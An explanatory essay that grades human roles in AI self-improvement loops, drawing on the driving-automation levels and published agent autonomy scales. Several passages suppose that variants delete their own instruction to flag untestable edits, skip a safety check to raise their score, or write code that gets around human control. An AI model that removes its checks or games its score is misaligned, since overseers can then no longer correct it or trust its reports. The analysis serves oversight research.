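# Autonomy Levels for AI Systems That Improve AI: Grading the Human Role

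## Which jobs can a human do in a loop where AI improves AI?

In an improvement loop, people or machines repeatedly propose changes to an AI system, test them and build on the ones they keep. People used to do nearly all of this work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. Several groups have responded by proposing autonomy levels, which are numbered ranks for how a process divides work or authority between humans and a machine, much like the levels engineers use for automated cars.

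The process these levels try to grade is usually called recursive self-improvement. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that a capable enough machine could design better machines. Current definitions differ over whether humans may take part. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines it as AI helping with its own research and development, so that the resulting better systems can help even more. It adds that weak loops of this kind, with humans still involved, are arguably running already. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that no system can do this yet. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement is happening there.

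The broad definition of recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system helps to produce the next, works better for grading. It leaves the human share to be measured, whereas the narrow definition sets it at zero. It also covers more than a single program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a distributed system of AI agents, humans, automated tests and computers can also improve itself recursively, and that anyone describing such a system must therefore specify how much humans are involved, and where.

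People want a scale partly because claims of self-improvement are hard to compare. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that in work on software agents, "recursive self-improvement" now covers loops that improve prompts and tools while the underlying model stays frozen. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Twenty-six claimed a better procedure for making improvements, but only 4 of those had compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point on the same budget. Companies also want a way to report how far automation has gone, and governments may want to write rules about it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions reporting requirements, regulatory thresholds and mandatory minimum levels of human involvement as decisions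 that policymakers may face. A rule proposed in a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". Applying that rule to a real laboratory requires knowing which step the human should approve and which step the human should assist with.

### An invented loop, step by step

Suppose a software team has a coding agent, a program that reads and writes code on its own until it finishes a task. The agent has two parts. One is a large language model, which the team cannot change. The other is the scaffold, which Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe as the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that govern how the model is used. The scaffold is ordinary text and code, and the agent's trade is editing text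 and code, so the agent can edit its own scaffold. The team sets up a loop:

1. The team wants an agent that fixes more bugs. It collects 100 old bugs with known fixes and decides to count how many an agent repairs. The starting agent repairs 40.
2. The team decides what the agent may change: the prompts, the tools and the control code. The model, the 100 bugs and the program that runs the loop are off limits.
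3. The agent reads the logs of its own failures and writes ten edited copies of its scaffold. Each copy is a variant. One might have a better search tool, another an instruction to rerun the tests before finishing.
4. A test program runs every variant on the 100 bugs and records the scores.
5. The loop keeps the three best variants and drops the other seven. In the next round, the three survivors write the next ten edits.
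6. After twenty rounds the team picks one variant and installs it as the agent that everybody uses.

Twenty rounds of ten variants on 100 bugs make 20,000 test runs, which already suggests which steps a team would want to automate.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a close practical counterpart to this loop. Its coding agent studies its own test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code, and a benchmark then scores the result. Over 80 iterations, with the language model frozen, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. In more recent runs by Ren and colleagues, the same method raised the score from 60% to 86.7% on 60 tasks from the newer SWE-bench Pro.

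### The six functions

The six steps correspond to six functions: setting the objective, defining the search space, proposing variants, evaluating them, selecting among them and deploying the result. The boundaries between these functions need careful definition.

The objective includes the score used to measure it. The team wants to fix more bugs, but the loop works to raise the number fixed out of 100. That number can stop reflecting what the team wants, and the objective itself can become outdated. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes loops that look healthy by every internal measure while optimising something no longer worth having. Detecting this requires judging the loop by criteria other than its own.

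The search space is the set of changes the loop may try, so whoever defines it also decides what the loop cannot change. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite any of its agent code, in a language that can express any computable program. But Zhang and colleagues fixed the rules for choosing which agents to build on, and the agents cannot change those rules, even with such an enormous search space.

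Selection involves two choices that are easy to confuse: which variants to build on during the search, and which one to hand over at the end. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) uses a separate rule for each, and a human could make one choice and delegate the other. "Keep the three best" is only one possible policy. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a variant's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score and falls with the number of offspring it already has, so even weak variants are sometimes chosen.

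Selection also doesn't have to rest on scores. Ren and colleagues built a loop in which the agent writes several edits from the same parent, reads the resulting code, and combines the compatible parts into one descendant. The only tests inside the loop are pass-or-fail checks that the program still works. No variant attempts a benchmark task until the search is over, yet the final agent scored 85.6%, about a point below the Darwin Gödel Machine in the same comparison. This loop has almost no task evaluation, but the agent still has to select which changes to carry forward.

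Deployment begins when a variant leaves the test. In the invented loop, the variant then starts to work on code that the team's customers depend on. Deployment also includes using the variant as the basis for the next system, so one decision to deploy can set the starting point for another loop.

People usually hand over proposing and evaluating first, because these make up most of the labour and a computer can do the scoring where a test suite exists. In nearly all the work that Chen, Wang and Qu survey, software generates the improvement signal, while humans audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic kept control of the objective but let a group of AI agents design every experiment. They gave the agents a scoring rubric and an open problem, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap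 between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, compared with about 23% for two human researchers working for a week. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

AI can also take over selection. The most autonomous system in the survey, A-Evolve-Training, ran the later training stages of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no human in the loop. When it detected that its internal score had stopped tracking outside performance, it changed its search policy. Humans had still specified the objective and the search space.

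Nearly all the systems that anyone wants to grade automate proposing and evaluating, so those two functions do little to distinguish them. Disputes about levels concern the other four functions, including which of them should define a level.

### Autonomy, capability and recursion

Autonomy describes who performs a function or decides on it, while capability describes how well the function is done. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system, with the goal and the measure fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The exact multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, but the human and the machine divided the work the same way in both tests, so capability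 rose greatly while autonomy did not change.

Conversely, if the invented agent made only useless edits and nobody was watching, the loop would be highly autonomous but ineffective. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on the language model of the same name, warns that its levels describe autonomy rather than productivity gains or output quality. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) concludes that autonomy and effectiveness need separate evidence. Evidence of autonomy comes from who chose and carried out the changes, while evidence of effectiveness comes from controlled comparisons of the results.

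A loop is recursive if the gain from one round helps produce the gain in the next. If the original agent, rather than the surviving variants, wrote the edits in all twenty rounds of the invented loop, the loop would no longer be recursive, because no improved agent would be making improvements. Scores might well keep rising as good edits accumulated, and the humans would do the same jobs as before.

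Zhang and colleagues ran roughly this comparison, and the version with an unchanging editor did worse than the full system. That is decent evidence that recursion helped, but it doesn't show that the later agents were better improvers. To show that, Chen, Zhu and Zheng ask for a swap test, in which an early and a late improver get the same starting system and budget, and the successors they build are compared. Without a common start, a late agent may build better successors more because it started with a better system than because it is better at improving.

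*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between "weak" self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed framework, and "strong" self-improvement, which raises the capacity to improve. According to the paper, no deployed system had convincingly shown the strong kind.

Recursion can also occur when the AI has very little autonomy. Engineers who use this year's model to help write the training code for next year's are in a recursive loop even if they direct every step. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research organisation as the system that improves, with better AI raising the productivity of later research after some delay. This mechanism does not require removing humans from the research.

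### Labour and authority

The invented team now has a lead, who receives a message at the end of each round listing the top three variants. She can reject any of them. Over twenty rounds, she approves all sixty.

Selection involves both labour, meaning doing the work, and authority, meaning the right to decide or veto. Here the program does the labour and the human has the authority. Real systems have the same split. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) describes a training loop in which humans set up the machinery and afterwards only approve training launches and the promotion or pruning of versions. Humans can also do labour without having authority. For example, engineers could write new test bugs whenever the loop requests them but have no say over which variants survive.

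The value of an unused veto depends on whether its holder would use it when it mattered. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows that people can use the same formal right very differently. The company's coding agent used to ask users for permission by default before it acted, and they approved 97% of these requests. When the agent presented plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them.

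Most of the requests were probably harmless, so an approval rate of 97% does not prove inattention. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because the testers were not working on their own projects and the company published the numbers to justify replacing the requests with an automatic check. The decline over a session still suggests that the team lead may be less likely to catch a dangerous request by round twenty.

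Chan and colleagues define oversight as both understanding the process and having informed control over it, and they note that the capacity for oversight does not guarantee that any takes place. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless. That seems too strong as a claim about the lead's authority, since she can still halt round twenty-one and her employer can still hold her responsible for what she let through. But it is about right as a claim about what her sixty approvals contributed to the agent's quality. The International Dialogues statement calls for both authority and labour in its phrase "approval and assistance".

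A function profile, which records who performs each function without merging the answers into one number, can keep the two apart. For the invented loop it looks like this:

| Function | Who does the work | Who can decide or veto |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the objective | Team | Team |
| Defining the search space | Team | Team |
| Proposing variants | Agent | Agent, within the search space |
| Evaluating variants | Test program | Team, through its choice of test |
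| Selecting variants in each round | Loop program | Team lead |
| Deploying the result | Team | Team |

This loop's round-by-round selection would count as automated on a scale based on who does the work, but as human on one based on who has the authority.

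## What do the driving-automation levels grade, and what carries over?

Car engineers faced the same difficulty earlier, because people and software share the job of driving and others need to know who does which part. Their usual scale comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, first published it in 2014 and wrote the current text with ISO, the international standards organisation. The April 2021 edition is still the newest, but a revision began in August 2023, according to the project page *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* from DIN, the German standards institute.

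### The driving task, the design domain and the fallback

SAE's central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other drivers.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as places, weather, times of day and types of road. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

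The fallback is the response when the system fails or reaches the edge of its design domain. A human or the software must then keep driving or bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on. SAE treats the fallback as a separate job because a system that drives well may still be unable to handle these situations.

The six levels record who does each job, and under what conditions:

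| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Human on standby | Limited |
| 4, high | System | System | System | Limited |
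| 5, full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

From Level 1 upwards, each step essentially changes one column, but the columns cover very different things. The software handles either steering or speed at Level 1 and both at Level 2. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is Level 1, and adding continuous lane centring makes the combination Level 2. At both levels, the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

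At Level 3 the software takes over monitoring from the human. The human may look away, but must respond when the car signals for help or when something obviously breaks. SAE compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The human should notice a burst tyre, for example, but need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror. After signalling for help, the car must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds.

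At Level 4 the software also performs the fallback, so the human can sleep. Level 5 gives the software the same jobs as Level 4 but removes the limits on conditions, so the car can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

*If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) explains the scale using Waymo's robotaxis as the everyday example of Level 4. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from every freeway in the state after some of them drove into an active construction closure. *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026) reports that the department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". The taxis remained Level 4 after the ban. The regulator changed where Waymo may drive, while the design domain is what Waymo built the cars to handle, but either kind of limit can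 tighten a great deal without changing the level.

SAE acknowledges that the human's role and the driving conditions are independent, and that it merged them into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description therefore needs both the level and the conditions the system is designed for (its design domain). A higher level doesn't imply greater capability. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that handles open roads and bad weather is much harder to build.

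### The destination lies outside the driving task

SAE divides driving into three kinds of effort. Operational effort covers split-second corrections, such as those that keep the car in its lane. Tactical effort covers decisions in traffic, such as when to overtake. Strategic effort covers deciding whether, when and where to go, and by which route. The dynamic driving task includes only operational and tactical effort.

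Even a Level 5 car goes where somebody sends it. SAE avoids the word "autonomous" partly because the most advanced driving systems still follow their users' commands and are not self-governing.

The exclusion still applies when software makes the strategic choices. SAE notes that a robotaxi fleet may automate its timing, routes and even destinations, in line with purposes set by whoever dispatches the cars. A taxi's level is the same whether software or a human dispatcher picks its next destination.

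An improvement loop's objective corresponds to a car's destination. J3016 does not grade who chooses the destination, so a literal adaptation would not grade who sets the objective. If one team tells its agent to fix more bugs, and another lets its agent decide what to improve and write its own test, both loops would be Level 4 as long as they can run and recover without help. This gap is harmless for most cars, because passengers normally know where they want to go, but it matters much more in AI research, where choosing what to work on is a large part of the job.

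### Translating the terms to the invented loop

The driving terms have fairly natural counterparts in the bug-fixing loop:

| Driving term | Closest counterpart in the loop |
|---|---|
| Choosing the destination | Setting the objective, including the 100-bug score |
| Dynamic driving task | Running the rounds: writing edits, testing them and keeping three |
| Watching the road | Noticing misbehaving variants or a misleading score |
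| Operational design domain | The range of changes that the tests can judge reliably |
| Request to intervene | Pausing the loop and alerting the team lead |
| Fallback | Noticing a bad variant and reverting it |
| Minimal risk condition | The last version known to work, with the loop paused |

The counterpart of the design domain is the set of changes that the loop can reliably evaluate, which is narrower than the search space. Suppose all 100 bugs come from small programs. The agent may still edit the way it handles very large ones, because its tools and prompts are open to change, but that edit would fall outside the design domain because the tests wouldn't show whether it helped. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 systems to enforce their own limits and to refuse to operate beyond them. A loop at those levels would likewise need a way to recognise edits that its tests can't evaluate, which is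 probably harder than recognising the end of a freeway.

With these counterparts, the software at Level 2 would write, test and select the edits while the team lead checked every round for problems. At Level 3 she could do other work, as long as she stepped in when the loop alerted her. At Level 4 the loop would detect a bad variant, restore the previous version and pause on its own. Level 5 would extend this to any change that a competent engineer could make and test.

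Since the team lead can veto variants in every round, the invented loop is roughly Level 2 on paper. Her sixty approvals in a row would not raise it to Level 3, even if she had stopped reading. SAE assigns a level by how the makers intend the system to work, and the level stays the same if a person neglects their part. For example, a Level 3 user who falls asleep in the driver's seat still counts as the person on standby.

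A system can also be rated at a high level and still need some human work. When a Level 4 car meets unexpected roadworks, it may request a route around them from a person in a remote office. SAE still counts the car as performing the whole driving task, because the person gives advice and doesn't steer. By the same reasoning, a loop could remain at Level 4 while engineers regularly answered its requests and helped it resume.

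The levels grade how the work is divided more than who has authority. A Level 3 car must hand over the driving as soon as its user asks, whereas a Level 4 car may delay, for instance until it has finished a tight bend. The one-line definitions of the levels omit this difference, which would matter a great deal to a team lead trying to stop a loop.

The driving levels grade only proposing, evaluating and selecting, three of the six functions in an improvement loop. They don't grade setting the objective, which is a strategic choice. They also don't grade who sets the limits, because the manufacturer defines the design domain at every level. Deployment resembles putting a car into service, and SAE leaves the decision to switch the system on to a driver or dispatcher even at Level 5. Nearly all existing loops automate proposing and evaluating, so a literal copy of the scale would separate them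 mainly by who selects variants and who recovers from mistakes.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike cars, the surviving agents in the hypothetical loop write their successors, so the system graded in round one no longer exists in round twenty.

This undermines the way SAE assigns levels. According to SAE, no set of tests can conclusively establish a driving system's level, so the manufacturer assigns one from its knowledge of the design, development and testing. Nobody knows the round-twenty agent that well, because the team designed only the first agent and the loop around it. Suppose the first agent's prompts included an instruction to flag any edit that the tests could not judge. A later variant might delete that instruction to save time, and a Level 3 loop would lose its request to intervene though nobody had decided to remove it. The team could guard against this by keeping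 the instruction outside the search space, or by reassigning the level before each deployment.

The design domain can also shrink. After many rounds of selecting edits on the same 100 bugs, some surviving edits will help with those bugs and little else, so a rise in the score becomes weaker evidence of improvement. One car's repeated use of a road doesn't weaken the road as a test of driving in this way.

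The fallback also suits cars better because many of their failures appear within seconds, and a stopped car is usually safer than a faulty moving one. A loop's mistakes may surface many rounds later. Suppose an edit in round three makes the agent skip a slow safety check. The agent then fixes more bugs within its time limit, so its score rises and its descendants take over. When somebody notices in round fifteen, all three survivors may carry the fault. Going back to the survivors of round two would discard thirteen rounds and 13,000 test runs. If the team had already deployed a descendant, restoring the old scaffold would not repair the code that descendant had written for customers.

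The team also couldn't count on the loop to request help, because the fault improved the only number the loop tracked. A loop can detect such a fault automatically if it has an outside measure to compare with its own score, as A-Evolve-Training did. Anyone who claims that a loop performs its own fallback should therefore state which errors it can detect and how many rounds it can undo.

### Criticisms of the driving levels

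SAE calls the levels "nominal rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different arrangements and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. Many people still read the numbers as a ladder of progress. SAE also rejects fractional levels, but Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, found suppliers advertising "Level 2+" systems. The plus sign suggests something close to Level 3, although the driver must still supervise. They also cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, before any Level 3 car had reached the European market. Advertising and product names probably explain part of that figure, so it is weak evidence against the levels themselves.

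Specialists also misapply the levels. Kim and colleagues list lane keeping assistance as Level 1, but SAE excludes it from the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. They seem to have meant continuous lane centring. SAE is partly to blame for people reading the levels as a ladder, since it numbered them from 0 to 5 and counts "a step-wise progression through the levels" among its changes to an earlier German scheme. The levels do rise with the number of jobs the software does, so the ladder reading is wrong only when someone takes the number as a measure of safety, difficulty or quality.

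Another complaint is that a single number combines too many things. Kim and colleagues want separate descriptions of what the system can do, the conditions it works in and what the human is responsible for. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects to one-dimensional levels and proposes separate axes for automation and human control, so that a design can score high on both. An improvement loop could do this if the agent wrote every edit and the team had clear logs, good tests and an easy way to undo changes. A scale on which more automation always means less human control can't represent such a loop.

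Defenders of the levels mostly argue that a shared vocabulary is worth keeping despite its flaws. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021) accepts some of the criticism but favors improving the levels over starting again. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) surveyed the alternatives and found none as widely accepted. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) traces how the document grew from common technical terms to cover human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the document, said in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that she wanted to keep it at the level of a "Constitution" and let other groups write the detailed definitions.

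These replies are persuasive about the value of common terms. Wide acceptance is weaker evidence that the categories are right, since an established vocabulary is difficult to replace even when it is mediocre. Kim and colleagues, though critics, concede that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. In a workshop with seven experts, they also found that policymakers switch from levels to specific features when they need precision to draft rules. Owners' manuals for the six Level 2 systems they checked described the manufacturer's named features and did not use the levels. A company reporting on its improvement loops could similarly give a level as shorthand and a function profile for anyone who needs the detail.

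### How well do people supervise automation?

The most serious objection concerns the job Level 2 leaves to the human. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) use the term "leftover allocation" for the way designers automate whatever the technology permits and assume that a person will do the rest. The rest is mostly watching for rare failures, and engineers have known since the 1950s that people cannot keep this up for long. Canellas and Haga compare the driver to a member of a two-person team who never sees the instructions, must finish the assignment at any moment without notice, and takes all the blame if it fails. They add that Thomas Sheridan, who originated levels of automation in 1978, never intended them as a prescription for design.

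SAE responds that J3016 classifies systems and imposes no requirements, so a Level 2 label doesn't guarantee that the human can do the job. That is a fair defence of a classification scheme, but it doesn't help a regulator or an AI company that treats "a human supervises every round" as a safeguard, because the safeguard works only if the human can actually supervise.

Several field trials have measured what supervising drivers do. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) gave ten volunteers a Volvo S90 with adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that adds lane centring. They counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took their hands off the wheel. At the start, disengagement was about as common with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used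 to partial automation*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, reports that after a month, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than twice as likely to be disengaged as at the start.

Many of the same researchers then analysed 29 more drivers in three groups (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*). This time the rise over the month did not appear in every group. In one group, drivers were about as likely to do other things in the first two weeks as in the last two. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that they were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. Reagan concluded that all three groups were more distracted with the technology.

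In a separate study, IIHS researchers and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They tracked how often the drivers set off the car's attention reminders, stronger warnings and emergency slowdowns. IIHS concluded overall that drivers quickly learn to get around such limits.

The trials used small groups of volunteers, and the researchers measured attention rather than crashes. The results support the claim that people watch less carefully when software does the driving. The evidence that attention keeps falling with experience is weaker, since one of the three later groups was just as distracted from the start. The pattern still resembles Anthropic's test of its coding agent, in which testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

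A loop can wait overnight for a team lead's decision, while a Level 3 car may give its user only seconds. But a driver who looks up can usually see what is wrong, and the lead may have to read several rounds of unfamiliar code first. The driving results therefore apply better to whether she will keep checking than to whether she will understand what she sees.

The design of the system also seems to affect whether supervisors intervene. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly use partial automation. Owners whose systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering were 40% to 48% less likely than owners whose systems switch off to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. Lead author Alexandra Mueller suggests that people hesitate to step in when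 they must reactivate the system every time. Owners' statements about what they would do are weaker evidence than their behaviour on the road, and people who choose different brands may differ in other ways. But the explanation is plausible, and it would apply to the team lead. If rejecting one variant forced her to restart the whole round, she would have a reason to let doubtful variants through.

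## What do the published levels of AI agent autonomy grade?

The driving levels all describe one activity, but people may ask an AI agent to plan a trip, write a report or edit its own code, so a scale for agents in general can't start from a single task. The word "agent" also has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, in which agents independently accomplish tasks on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's definition concerns the work a user no longer has to do, and Anthropic's what the model controls. Similarly, some published levels grade the roles of the AI and its user, while others grade how much the software does or decides without direction.

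### Roles for the AI and for its user

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Alongside their levels of capability they set out six levels of autonomy, named after the AI's part in the work:

- **Level 0, no AI:** a human does everything, such as sketching with a pencil.
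- **Level 1, tool:** the human controls the whole task and hands over dull parts of it, such as checking grammar.
- **Level 2, consultant:** the AI does substantial work, such as summarising documents or generating code, but only when a human calls on it.
- **Level 3, collaborator:** the human and the AI work as equals and coordinate their goals and tasks.
- **Level 4, expert:** the AI drives the work, and the human gives feedback or does some subtasks.
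- **Level 5, agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

Only the definition of Level 3 mentions goals. A team that chooses its objective together with its AI would be at Level 3, while a team that gives its AI a fixed objective and lets it run would be at Level 4, even though the first team's AI has more influence over what gets built.

Level 5 also includes a standard of quality. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at this level behaves as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when needed. An agent that did everything by itself, without oversight, but made only useless or harmful edits would therefore fall short of Level 5.

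Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the user's role instead:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Helps on request and offers suggestions | Directs all the work |
| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edits the plan or takes over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for advice | Gives feedback, pauses the agent or requests changes |
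| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves, rejects or supplies things like passwords |
| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

The example for all five levels uses the same agent, tools and request, which is for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy. At L1 the user looks for studies while the agent suggests search terms. At L5 the agent produces the whole report, including the data analysis. The line between L3 and L4 depends on the kind of question the agent asks. An L3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas an L4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it.

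The "user" in this scheme is the person or AI agent that makes the initial request. This definition suits systems made of many agents, but it means a low level doesn't guarantee any human involvement. If a managing agent started the bug-fixing loop and directed every edit, the editing agent would be at L1 with no human taking part.

Others already use these levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them to help organisations sort their internal agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, refers to L2 in its inclusion criteria.

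### What the software does or decides

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents. At A.0 the agent can do only what its principal, the person or people it acts for, dictates. At A.1 it automates a single task. At A.2 it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay ready to take control. At A.3 it performs most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it can do everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. At A.5 it does everything without oversight.

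SAE was able to define the driving task first and then record who does each part. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refer to "all tasks" and "the majority of tasks" without listing the tasks, which leaves much to judgement, as their own examples show. They put AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems, although nobody advises it on its moves. They also put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a general assistant that can carry out long sequences of actions on a computer, at A.3.

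Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate agents on three scales besides autonomy, which are efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are), the complexity of its goals, and the generality of its skills. On efficacy, AlphaGo gets E.1 because it acts only on a simulated board, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets E.3 because it can operate real software, and a Waymo taxi gets E.4 because it acts in the physical world. They call the four ratings together an agentic profile, which can distinguish systems that have the same autonomy level.

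Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, look inside the program and grade how much of its flow the AI model controls, meaning which pieces of code run and in what order:

| Type of system | What the model controls | What humans control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | The whole flow |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | How each function works |
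| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to run, when, how and for how long | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Creating and running new code | Nothing |

An engineer can often work out a system's level on this scale by reading its source code, but the top level has two definitions. In the table, a system reaches it by creating and running new code. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run code, so under the table's definition one would be fully autonomous even in a sealed test environment where a human approves every command. Under the stricter definition, its level would depend on the constraints, which the scale doesn't grade.

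### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top level. They considered how giving agents more control changes the benefits and risks to 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy can make an accurate agent more useful, but they conclude that it also increases the risks to people, and safety is their greatest concern. Much of their argument depends on the difference between the top two levels. Developers control the code that a multi-step agent can use, so they can, for example, block its communication with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may be able to act in ways that the developers did not foresee, including getting around human control.

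Supporters of full autonomy have argued that it could counterbalance human error, or that AGI would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over AGI. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People found the error by cross-checking different warning systems.

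The point about unforeseen code is good. The rest of the analysis draws on product descriptions, surveys, case studies and news articles, so it is better evidence for the direction of the risk than for its size. It also doesn't show that danger jumps when an agent starts writing code. A multi-step agent with access to a bank account could empty it using only the functions its developers supplied. And the people in 1980 could compare independent warning systems, while a team lead who sees only the loop's own scores has nothing to check them against.

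Other writers would permit full autonomy in some cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call it undesirable unless an agent's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are well aligned and significantly limited. Feng and colleagues think careful development of L5 agents may be justified in a closed environment. They also think some material may be so complex that a user's intervention would make the result worse.

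An improvement loop can run all its tests in isolation, but its purpose is to produce an agent for use outside. The closed-environment exception would therefore cover the invented loop's 20,000 test runs but not the agent that the team installs afterwards.

### Does autonomy follow from capability?

Part of this dispute comes from different definitions of autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as a capacity to act without external direction, so more capable systems tend to have more of it. Feng and colleagues define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which makes it a design decision. On their definition, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has less autonomy than a program that only runs calculations but does so unsupervised in the background all day.

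Feng and colleagues say this departs from earlier frameworks, including those of Morris and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues, which they read as linking powerful capabilities only to the higher levels. That is a little unfair to Morris and colleagues, who say that capability "unlocks" ways of working with AI but does not determine which one people choose. They point out that learner drivers may still need a car with no automation even after fully self-driving cars become common.

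The remaining disagreement is about weak agents. Morris and colleagues expect full autonomy to work only with AI that matches or beats 99% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks, whereas Feng and colleagues would let a simple agent run alone on a simple job. Both can be right, because Feng and colleagues describe the level of autonomy a developer can set, while Morris and colleagues predict the level people will successfully adopt.

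Changing a setting can be enough to raise an agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced its coding agent's permission requests with an automated check by default, a switch that didn't itself require a new model. Users went from approving individual actions to hearing from the agent mainly when the check blocks something, which is close to L4. The automated check doesn't count as the user because it didn't request the work, so replacing a human approver with software raises the level even if the software checks more carefully.

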